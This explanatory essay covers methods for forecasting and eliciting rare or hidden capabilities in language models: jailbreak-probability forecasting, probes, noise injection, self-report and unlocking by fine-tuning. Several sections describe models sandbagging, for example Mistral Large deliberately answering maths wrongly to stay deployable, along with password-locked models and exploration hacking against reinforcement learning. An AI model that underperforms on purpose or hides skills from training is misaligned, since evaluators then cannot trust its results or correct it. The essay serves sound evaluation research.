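Sorting failed attempts works best when an attempt leaves a long record with an identifiable mistake. A one-line refusal gives an evaluator very little to sort. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from refusals and other failed prompts by measuring how likely each one was to work.

The elicitation probability p of a query is the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour in question. An evaluator can estimate it by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens can more quickly choose one specific harmful answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. This gives the probability of that answer in a single pass, even if it is one in a million and the model would refuse on every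 ordinary test.

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Draw a set of queries from the distribution that attackers are expected to use, and find p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each one to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the best of n queries, and convert it back into a probability.

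If S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ, the method assumes that log S(ψ) = aψ + b for high scores. Setting S equal to 1/n gives a forecast score of −(log n + b)/a. Because the score uses a double logarithm, any forecast converts back into a probability below 1.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel, has a tail that is straight when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues expected a Gumbel partly by analogy with how a language model's errors shrink steadily as its training grows. Their argument makes the straight line plausible, but evaluators need data to check whether it holds for a particular model and set of queries.

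Suppose that the best of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the best of 1,000 has one in ten thousand (10^−4). In a single set of 1,000 queries, these would be roughly the tenth-highest and the highest values, which are the two ends of the fit. A straight line in ψ means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds.

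| Number of queries | Highest p | Exponent | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60, or 1.7% | −1.78 | −1.41 |

Sending the best of the 100,000 queries 100 times would give about an 81% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. But nobody has that query, and the evaluator has only 1,000 queries that almost never work and a reason to think a larger batch would contain a much better one.

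An attacker with 100,000 queries wouldn't know which one was best either. Suppose he sends each of them once. The fitted line implies about a 10% chance of at least one success across all the queries, including the weaker ones. If he sends each query ten times, the chance is about 65%. So an evaluator who has never seen the model produce the behaviour can conclude that, if the line holds and the attacker can recognise a success, the behaviour is elicitable with a million attempts but not with 100,000.

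### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a model without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers removed any that already contained the key term of the answer. They made forecasts from small sets of these queries and compared the forecasts with the highest elicitation probability in much larger sets. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

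Forecasts of the best of 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Results across all settings, some of which used only 100 queries, were weaker, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250). A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened in 34% of forecasts with the line and 72% with the bell curve.

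Across settings, 72% of the tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 1,000. Most of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was still below 0.02. Larger evaluation sets made the forecasts more accurate. For a forecast of the best of 10,000 queries, the average error fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

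Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is a poor stand-in for harmful help because the model could give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the best query so far would remain the best. When no query in the small set worked more than half the time but one in the large set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. This is good evidence that the method can support existence claims, but it doesn't measure how often the forecast would raise a false alarm.

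The forecasts were less useful for choosing how to search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% if they had always picked the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

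These experiments mostly measured how often a model's refusal training fails. To forecast a capability with the same method, an evaluator would use a helpful-only model and define the behaviour as producing a correct solution. If p is indistinguishable from zero for every query, the evaluator has no tail to fit and needs a Bayesian argument about the failed search instead.

### Asking the same question ten thousand times

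Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking only one answer to a request can miss many harmful ones. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round refusals. They recorded each model's most likely answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers to each. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

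| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many tries, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that drew only harmless answers would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. The error rate can't have been that high for every model, because the judge flagged at least one answer on only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. Most of the rise for the two Llama models is therefore probably real, unless their refusals are easier to mistake for harmful answers. The figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B are less reliable.

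The table also shows that a one-try test can make two models look equally safe when they aren't. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie after one try but are ten percentage points apart after 10,000 tries.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate p with fewer samples, and for harmful answers in general rather than one sentence picked in advance. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then sampled from that version and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the unsafe one. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around one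 in ten thousand from 500 samples. It requires the model's weights, so most outside evaluators couldn't use it.

They also used these estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, and the forecasts were accurate. But this test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used. The unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the evaluation set. Both came from a random split of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both sets.

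### Attackers who adapt

Jones and colleagues assumed that evaluators' and attackers' queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adjust to the model's responses. But a real attacker who gets half an answer will try variations on that prompt and abandon the others, and after a few rounds their prompts may look nothing like the evaluator's.

Angell and colleagues asked another model to rephrase each request without trying to make it more effective, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Direct sampling can easily check the higher estimate but not the lower one. If 25 rephrasings that weren't meant to be more effective can make that much difference, an attacker who deliberately works on the most promising wording could succeed more often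 than a forecast based on the original requests would suggest.

More data from the wrong source wouldn't solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that two distributions of queries can be arbitrarily similar by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the number of queries is large enough. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. When they based the forecast only on the mildest type of attack and tested it on the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

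### Ten points and missing kinds of query

The forecast also depends heavily on a few queries. In the worked example, the highest elicitation probability among the 1,000 queries was one in ten thousand, and the forecast for 100,000 queries was 1.7%. If that highest probability had been one in a thousand, the forecast would have been 18%. If it had been one in a hundred thousand, the forecast would have been 0.03%. A hundredfold range in one measurement produces a roughly 500-fold range in the forecast. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't eliminate it, and Jones and colleagues list it among the method's limitations.

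Schwarzer and Niekum independently tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they picked to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for 2,050 others, even though the second set was only about eight times as large.

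This seems to conflict with the earlier result that only 34% of forecasts were too low, but Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis of the errors suggests how both could be right. Part of the error is noise from using so few points, which tends to make forecasts too high when the points are placed in the usual way. If the true tail curves away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. And when the larger set contains a rare and especially effective kind of query that is missing from the smaller one, the forecast is too low, often badly. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each topic from a single instruction, so there were probably few rare kinds to miss. Real users write many kinds of prompts, and real attackers probably do too.

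A method from software testing could help with missing kinds. In fuzzing, testers run a program on many automatically generated inputs and, if no fault appears, want to know how much of the program's behaviour they haven't seen. One way to estimate this is the Good–Turing method, in which the chance that the next input is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs tried. If an evaluator sorts 1,000 queries by tactic and finds 20 tactics that occur only once, about 2% of further queries should use a tactic that isn't in the set, or roughly 2,000 out of 100,000. The estimate doesn't show whether any of those tactics would work, only how many queries the fitted line leaves out. Like the line, it assumes that new queries come from the same source as the old ones.

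Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst failures lie close to the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. A developer could do this before release, but it doesn't help an outside evaluator who has to assess the model as it is, or anyone worried about a thief who has the weights from before the fine-tuning.

### Searching for the rare query instead

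An evaluator could also search for the rare query and estimate its rarity while doing so. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They start with randomly generated prompts, keep those that produce the most severe behaviour, create variations that are at least as severe, and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the prompts each time, and 30% pass the severity threshold after three rounds, the estimated share of such prompts in the original distribution is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. The method needs only ordinary access to the model, and it induced severe behaviour in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the behaviours were excessively long and repetitive answers, which are much easier to score than help with a weapon.

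The estimates varied a great deal with how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates that users would encounter. But unlike a forecast, the search gives the evaluator working prompts that can be run again. For a dangerous capability, this may be a reason to prefer the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum chose to study extrapolation partly because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during an evaluation.

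## Indirect signs: internal activity, added noise, self-report and comparable models

When every attempt at a task fails outright, an evaluator has no near misses to extrapolate from, but other evidence may still suggest the model could do better. Evaluators can examine the model's internal activity, add random noise to its weights, ask it what it can do, or look at how similar models perform.

### Reading internal activity

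As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that reads information off one of these lists. To train a probe that recognises correct answers, researchers give the model many questions, each paired with a right or a wrong answer, and record the list h at a chosen layer. The probe learns a coefficient for each number (together called w) and a constant b, so that

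1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. The model itself doesn't change.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe like this to test whether models hold facts that they don't express. They studied three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The roughly 1,700 test questions covered facts such as a person's spouse or a book's author. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

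They measured knowledge of a fact as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The list had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma was to generate them put three pairs in the right order. Ranking them by the probability that Gemma would reply "True" when asked whether each was true put five in the right order, and ranking them by the probe's score put all eight in the right order.

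On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge in the models than the best measure based on output probabilities did. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it in any sample. This share fell to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

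Unlike the output-based measures, the probe learned from labelled examples, which gave it an advantage. It could have learned what right answers usually look like, for example that they tend to be better-known names. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by training the probe on right and wrong answers to the same question, all generated by the model.

Luck could also explain some of the 9%, which make up about 16% of the questions where every sample was wrong. A random ranking puts a single right answer above four wrong ones, as in the Volvo example, 20% of the time, but above 50 wrong ones only 2% of the time. Luck can't explain the average gap, though, which was statistically significant for every combination of model and type of question.

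### Whether readable means elicitable

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose answers.

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's default answer | 21.2% |
| The most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| The sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The same, with the correct answer added to the list if missing | 32.0% |
| A perfect judge choosing among the samples | 44.3% |

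The probe added 2.5 percentage points when it had to choose among the model's own answers. It would have added another 8.3 if the right answer had always been among them. Those 8.3 points represent knowledge that the probe could read but that sampling answers and choosing among them didn't elicit.

Another procedure might elicit an answer that can be read from the model's internal activity but that the model rarely or never generates. Somebody who wanted to know who makes a bus could list every bus manufacturer and score them all, without the model generating the name. They could also sample more, since an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries has an even chance of appearing within about 7,000. So if a short factual answer can be read from internal activity, it can often be elicited too, at least by an actor who has the weights and some labelled examples to train a probe on.

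Finding a long plan is harder than finding a name, because 20 decisions with 10 options each allow 10^20 possible plans. A probe that could score only finished plans would be little help, even if it recognised good ones perfectly, because there would be too many to check. If the probe could also score unfinished plans, the actor could settle one decision at a time and would need only 200 scores. Those scores would have to be very accurate, since a probe that picked the right option 90% of the time would get all 20 decisions right only 12% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues tested names, so their results don't show that any probe can score unfinished plans accurately enough. A model may be able to recognise a good plan that it couldn't produce, just as many people can recognise a good translation that they couldn't have written.

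Internal activity may also help show whether fine-tuning draws out a skill or adds one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned 18 models on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks and measured how this changed the models' internal activity. Most of the change was the same for every question. When the researchers kept only this constant part, the models retained 85% of the improvement. A constant change can't account for the differences between answers, so those must come from the original model's own processing. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models already had the expertise.

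However, the constant part also kept 74% of the gain on two further tasks with arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a lookup table, which the models could learn only from the fine-tuning data. An evaluator who measures 85% on a dangerous task therefore can't be sure that the model had the skill before fine-tuning.

### Probes for deception

Evaluators can also use probes to look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a contest. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find out which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked to hide some of their abilities. The blue team trained probes on the models' activity when they were told to play an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world.

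The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, and lower ones when the researchers later supplied the password. They missed Oak. The red team also caused false alarms by training some models to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, both of which raised the readings. Maple, a harmless model, also looked suspicious, but only because the blue team had compared it with a small set of very simple conversations. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. In the phase of the contest without fine-tuning, it classified one of the five models correctly.

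Later work gives similar reasons for caution. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that results from these probes vary between models and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), comparisons between probes and monitors that use only a model's outputs have had mixed results. A high probe reading gives evaluators reason to search harder, but they have little reason to stop because of a low one.

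Even a correct reading of deception suggests only that the model could do better than it did. It doesn't show how much better, so an evaluator can't tell from this alone whether the model would reach the threshold.

### Adding noise to the weights

Suppose a model can answer chemistry questions, but a prompt or training has given it a habit of answering them wrongly. Random changes to its weights damage both the skill and the habit. If the habit is more fragile, a moderate amount of noise can break it while leaving most of the skill intact, so the score goes up. In a model that is already performing at its best, noise should only lower the score.

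In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) introduced this as a test for sandbagging. They tried about 100 noise strengths, with five random patterns at each strength, and divided the best score by the score without noise. The table below shows some of these ratios.

| Model and reason for underperforming | Test | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio otherwise |
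|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, told to do badly | Hazardous knowledge | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Mistral-7B, told to do badly | Hazardous knowledge | 2.48 | 1.05 |
| Phi-3-medium, told to do badly | School science | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek-7B, password-locked | School maths | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large, given an incentive | School maths | 1.52 | 1.08 |

While looking through some files, Mistral Large found a developer's note saying it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at maths. It had not been told to do badly, but it then got only 66.6% of 30 problems right, while two versions with added noise got all 30. A simple classifier given only the ratios could tell underperforming models from others with 96% accuracy, even on models it hadn't been trained on.

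Some of the large ratios are less impressive than they look because the scores without noise were so low. No score can exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.29 means that Phi-3-medium scored at most 9.7% without noise. Random guessing among four options gets about 25%, so noise that made the model guess would have given a ratio of at least 2.6 without revealing any skill. However, a score so far below chance is already good evidence, without any added noise, that the model can recognise the right answers, because it has to avoid them.

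The best of 500 scores is also partly due to luck. Evaluators can correct for this by retesting the highest-scoring noisy version on new questions.

### How reliable the noise test is

Taylor and colleagues tried the noise test on Cedar and Oak after the contest. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they weren't. The ratios varied so much that, assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen sandbagging case would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen non-sandbagging case only about two times in three. Noise had a far larger effect on models that were simply told to do badly, typically doubling their scores.

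The ratio also rose when the models weren't hiding anything. It correlated closely (0.74) with how far each model had fallen below the original model that the red team had fine-tuned. This was true with and without the password, so the test seems to detect underperformance of any kind. That is a problem for someone trying to catch a deceptive model, but it matters much less for an existence claim, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a better procedure exists doesn't need to know why the current one falls short.

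A more serious problem is that noise can improve models with no known fault. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise to ordinary models thousands of times, kept the 50 versions that did best on some practice questions, and combined their answers to each test question by vote. This method often raised scores substantially, and helpful noise was easier to find in larger models. It also worked on an OLMo model, for which Gan and Isola could rule out intentional sandbagging because its training data and methods are public.

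Much of the gain can be superficial. Gan and Isola broke down one small model's gain on school maths and found that 19.0 percentage points came from answers that were already right but in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from problems the model had previously got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing the weights. They gave each version of the model a fixed random preference for some output tokens over others, then selected the best versions and had them vote as before. On a set of maths problems, this raised an OLMo model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of versions with noisy weights. Sampling 50 answers from the unaltered model and taking the most common one scored 77.7%. Much of the benefit attributed to noise in the weights therefore comes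 from generating many varied answers, choosing among them and voting.

On a chemistry test, some of the gain didn't come from skill. Random preferences in the output gave 42.7% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for noisy weights, because they led the model to choose the most common type of reaction more often. When Dufour and colleagues counted each type equally, noisy weights did better, with 29.7% compared with 26.7% for random preferences.

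An evaluator who gets a gain from noise should therefore check the answer format, count how often each answer appears, and test whether plain sampling and voting works as well. A gain that passes these checks is better evidence than a probe reading because the model has performed the task better. If the new score reaches the threshold, the evaluator has a working method and no longer needs an indirect argument. More often the score will rise but stay below the threshold, which shows that the original procedure wasn't the best available but not that any procedure would reach the threshold.

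Adding noise may also be least useful for the capabilities that worry evaluators most. Tice and colleagues point out that harder tasks may depend on more fragile skills, which noise could destroy before it stops the model from underperforming.

### Asking the model

The easiest sign to obtain is the model's own statement about what it can do. Developers might be able to train a model to make such statements accurately by rewarding it for being right. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty.

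Suppose a developer trains a model to report which tasks it can do, and rewards reports that match the evaluators' findings. The model could learn either to report what it believes or to predict what the evaluators will find. If the evaluators are always right during training, both earn the same reward. But if the model can do a task that the evaluators can't get it to do, an honest model would say that it can do the task, while a model that predicts the evaluators would say that it can't. Evaluators most need an honest answer in this case, because they have no working method for eliciting the capability.

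The theorem covers questions about any fact that developers can't observe directly, provided that three conditions hold:

- The evaluators make no mistakes during training.
- They would make mistakes in some situation outside it.
- The training process doesn't favour one model over another if both perform optimally in training.

Under these conditions, training may produce a model that predicts the evaluators instead of an honest one. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluators make mistakes during training in a pattern that a model can learn, every model that performs optimally will predict the evaluators and so be dishonest. Capability testing could easily meet that condition, for instance if the evaluators always fail on tasks that need a particular tool.

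The result is weaker than the title suggests. The theorem shows that training *may* produce a dishonest model but gives no probability, so it doesn't follow that ordinary models lie about their abilities or that their reports are worthless. Real training methods may favour some ways of answering over others, and nobody has shown that they favour the wrong one. The theorem also doesn't rule out training that uses a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model with enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones, so correct feedback can at least reward honesty.

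A simpler problem with ordinary models is that they may not know what they can do. The theorem assumes that the model has a definite belief about this. A model's ideas about language models may come largely from text written before it was trained, when models were weaker, so it could sincerely report that it can't do something and be wrong.

A model may also be less accurate than a probe at identifying what a task requires. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models' internal activity to predict whether a request needed outside information, needed a calculation or comparison, and would change anything in the world. The probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, depending on the model. The same models did substantially worse at classifying the requests in words. The comparison favoured the probes, which learned from 1,600 labelled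 examples, while the models were given four. The result also doesn't show that the models could do the tasks, because a model can represent that a request needs a calculation without being able to do the calculation.

Self-report did better in the study by Gekhman and colleagues. For every model and type of question tested, asking the model whether a particular answer was true ranked answers better than using the model's probability of generating them. Evaluators may therefore learn more by showing a model a specific solution and asking whether it would work than by asking whether it could produce one.

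Models sometimes admit, without being asked, that they are underperforming on purpose. In one of the tests by Tice and colleagues, Mistral Large wrote in its reasoning, "I will provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range." That is much stronger evidence than a reply to a direct question, because the model explained its failure while producing it. But evaluators can't count on such admissions. When the blue team in the auditing contest tried to get models to reveal that they were sandbagging, the sandbagging models made such statements no more often than the harmless ones.

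A model's statement that it can't do something is weak evidence. If its answer is that it can, evaluators can ask how and try the suggestion.

### Models of similar ability

If several models with similar general ability can do a task, another one probably can too. This inference is more reliable when the models are more closely comparable. The auditing contest allowed an unusually close comparison, because Cedar and Oak both came from the same Llama model, whose scores the researchers knew. On a set of hacking exercises, the original model scored 56%, Cedar 31% and Oak 28%. Anyone who knew the two models' origin would have had good reason to think that a better procedure could raise both scores. The password raised Cedar to 58% and Oak to 41%, and a little fine-tuning later raised them to 59% and 64%.

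The blue team had only a smaller, weaker Llama for comparison, not the original model, and this misled it in several ways. Different harmless models responded to different prompts, so a prompt that did nothing for the small Llama could help another model even if that model was hiding nothing. The blue team also suspected a model called Yew because it performed worse than expected for its size. Yew was a copy of the small Llama that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing, to inflate its parameter count.

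General ability doesn't reliably predict ability at a particular task, either. Maple scored 91% on a set of reasoning questions, compared with 61% for the small Llama, but won only 5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while the small Llama won 97%. When the blue team showed Maple a winning game, its success rate rose to 48%. The team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, but Maple was harmless. Its opponent always played the same way, so Maple could win by copying the example's moves. The example also helped it use the game's tools correctly.

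An evaluator can improve the comparison by using several related tasks instead of one general score, and by finding out what elicitation the other models needed. If a similar model reached the threshold only after weeks of work by experts, its success is little evidence that a beginner could get the same result from the model being evaluated.

### Component skills

Evaluators can also test the skills that a dangerous task requires, often on harmless problems, and infer whether a model could combine them. Suppose a task needs n skills and the model performs each correctly with probability p. Its chance of performing all n correctly in one attempt is at most p and at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. Where it falls in that range depends on whether the failures tend to happen together.

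| Skills needed, each 90% reliable | Lowest possible success rate | If failures are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 0% | 12% | 90% |

With three skills, the evaluator can conclude that the model would succeed at least 70% of the time. With 20, the component scores hardly narrow the range of possible success rates. If the actor can see when a step has failed and try it up to three times, and the tries are independent, the success rate with 20 skills rises from 12% to 98%.

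These figures assume that the model performs each skill as well during the task as it does in isolation. A separate test usually starts from clean, correct inputs, whereas each step in a real task starts from whatever the previous step produced. The model may also need a skill that the evaluator didn't think to test, such as noticing that the whole approach has stopped working. Testing a few pairs of consecutive steps would show whether performance drops when the model combines them.

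### Training data

A model could still be able to help with a dangerous activity even if its developer removed all the material about that activity from the training data. Suppose that two versions of a model differ only in whether their training data included cyberattack material, and that the filtered version scores 80% on a hacking test while the other scores 90%. The filtered version fails twice as often, but it can still do most of the test.

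One explanation may be that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming and knowledge of how computers work, which no developer would want to remove. Some cyberattack material might also have slipped through the filter, or the test might reward general programming more than a real attack would. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who inferred from the filtering alone that this model couldn't hack would be badly wrong.

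Filtering training data should work better against arbitrary facts than against general skills. A model can't work out who a stranger's spouse is, or reconstruct the lookup table in Gröger and colleagues' experiment, from other things it knows. If a dangerous task depends on one obscure fact that never appeared in training, that absence is good evidence that the model can't do the task unaided. But someone may be able to supply the missing fact in the prompt.

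Dangerous material in the training data is also weak evidence on its own, since a model can be trained on a text without learning to use it. This evidence is stronger when a similar model trained on the same material has already shown the skill.

### Ranking the signs

An indirect sign supports an existence claim better when fewer untested assumptions separate it from a model actually doing the task. By that standard, the signs rank as follows, from strongest to weakest:

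1. **A gain from noise that holds on new questions.** The model has already done better. The remaining question is whether some procedure would reach the threshold.
2. **Success by a close relative**, such as the model from which developers fine-tuned this one. The main risk is that later training removed the skill instead of hiding it.
3. **A probe that ranks right answers first.** This is strong evidence if the task needs a short answer from a list. For a long plan, it belongs below the next sign.
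4. **Success by models of similar ability, together with good scores on the component skills.** Either alone is weaker.
5. **A probe reading that suggests deception.** It gives a reason to suspect that the model is holding back, but no estimate of how much.
6. **The model's claim that it can do the task.** This moves up the list if the model describes a procedure that evaluators can try.
7. **Dangerous material in the training data.** Its absence is even less informative about a general skill.

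The ranking doesn't account for an evaluator's access to the model. To train probes or add noise, an evaluator usually needs the weights or a developer willing to run the tests, while anyone with an API account can ask questions and test component skills. The best sign available to an outside evaluator may therefore be the one ranked fourth. A gain from noise is also weak evidence of what an API customer could elicit, since only someone with the weights can add noise.

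Several signs of a capability are stronger evidence than one only if no single cause other than the capability could produce them all. Suppose the answers to a test leaked into the training data of a family of models. A probe would rank the right answers first, the model being tested would claim that it could do the task, and related models would score well, even if none of them had the underlying skill. Repeating the comparison on questions written after the models were trained would expose the leak.

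## Unlocking a capability by training when its trigger is unknown

An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can train it on a few solved examples of the task and test it on new ones, instead of relying on indirect signs. If the score reaches the threshold, they have a working procedure for eliciting the capability, though they may never learn whether some prompt would have worked without training. They can therefore make a method claim about training but, at most, an existence claim about prompting.

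### Models with a known hidden skill

To measure how well training draws out hidden capabilities, researchers need models whose hidden capabilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They call a capability hidden from someone if a reasonable prompt would elicit it but that person doesn't know the prompt. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the skill itself, as one containing a French–English dictionary would for translating single words.

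Researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without using the password. They could compare their results with the model's score when given the password, a target that an evaluator of an ordinary model doesn't have.

The tasks were writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On the first three, which need long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Doing the same on MMLU took a few hundred examples. A multiple-choice answer is one letter, so each example carries little information and is easy to memorise, whereas a program shows the model much more about how to do the task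 well.

Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked the ability to solve other kinds. This was true across types of maths problem, and mostly true even when Greenblatt and colleagues had used a different password for each subject.

In these experiments, the researchers added the lock to a finished model, which might have made it unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of digits. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the number of examples was still small. This check doesn't rule out the effect of another difference from natural cases. The larger models had specifically learned to do the task well when given the password, so the hidden skill may have been easier to elicit than one that a model picked up incidentally.

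### When good examples are missing

How much of a capability training unlocks depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models scored higher than Llama 7B but often far lower than they did with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't close the gap. They point out that this result weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

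Evaluators who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them. If so, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. Fifty rounds recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes. The method did much worse on maths, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that was very bad at maths, so it produced few right answers to reward.

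Fifty rounds of 640 attempts each total 32,000 attempts. Without any improvement, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would succeed about 32 times, while one that succeeds once in a million would have only a 3% chance of succeeding at least once.

A model could hide a skill from reinforcement learning by never showing a success, a strategy called exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built "locked" models that hold back in certain contexts, then tried to elicit their skills by reinforcement learning. On a programming benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of the test cases, while the locked model passed about 20% in the context where it held back. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of weakly locked versions to two or three times their starting level, but the score of a strongly locked version stayed roughly flat. When the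 researchers rewarded another locked model for correct answers to biology questions, it got worse in the context where it held back and improved everywhere else.

Supervised fine-tuning trains directly on correct examples, so it does not depend on the model's own attempts. It restored the biology model's accuracy from 80% to 98% in 10 training steps, using a pool of 2,560 examples. The strongly locked programming model took about 100 steps, using examples from a smaller model after the researchers had filtered out its mistakes. Jang and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning as a sanity check because good examples may not exist for the capabilities that worry evaluators most.

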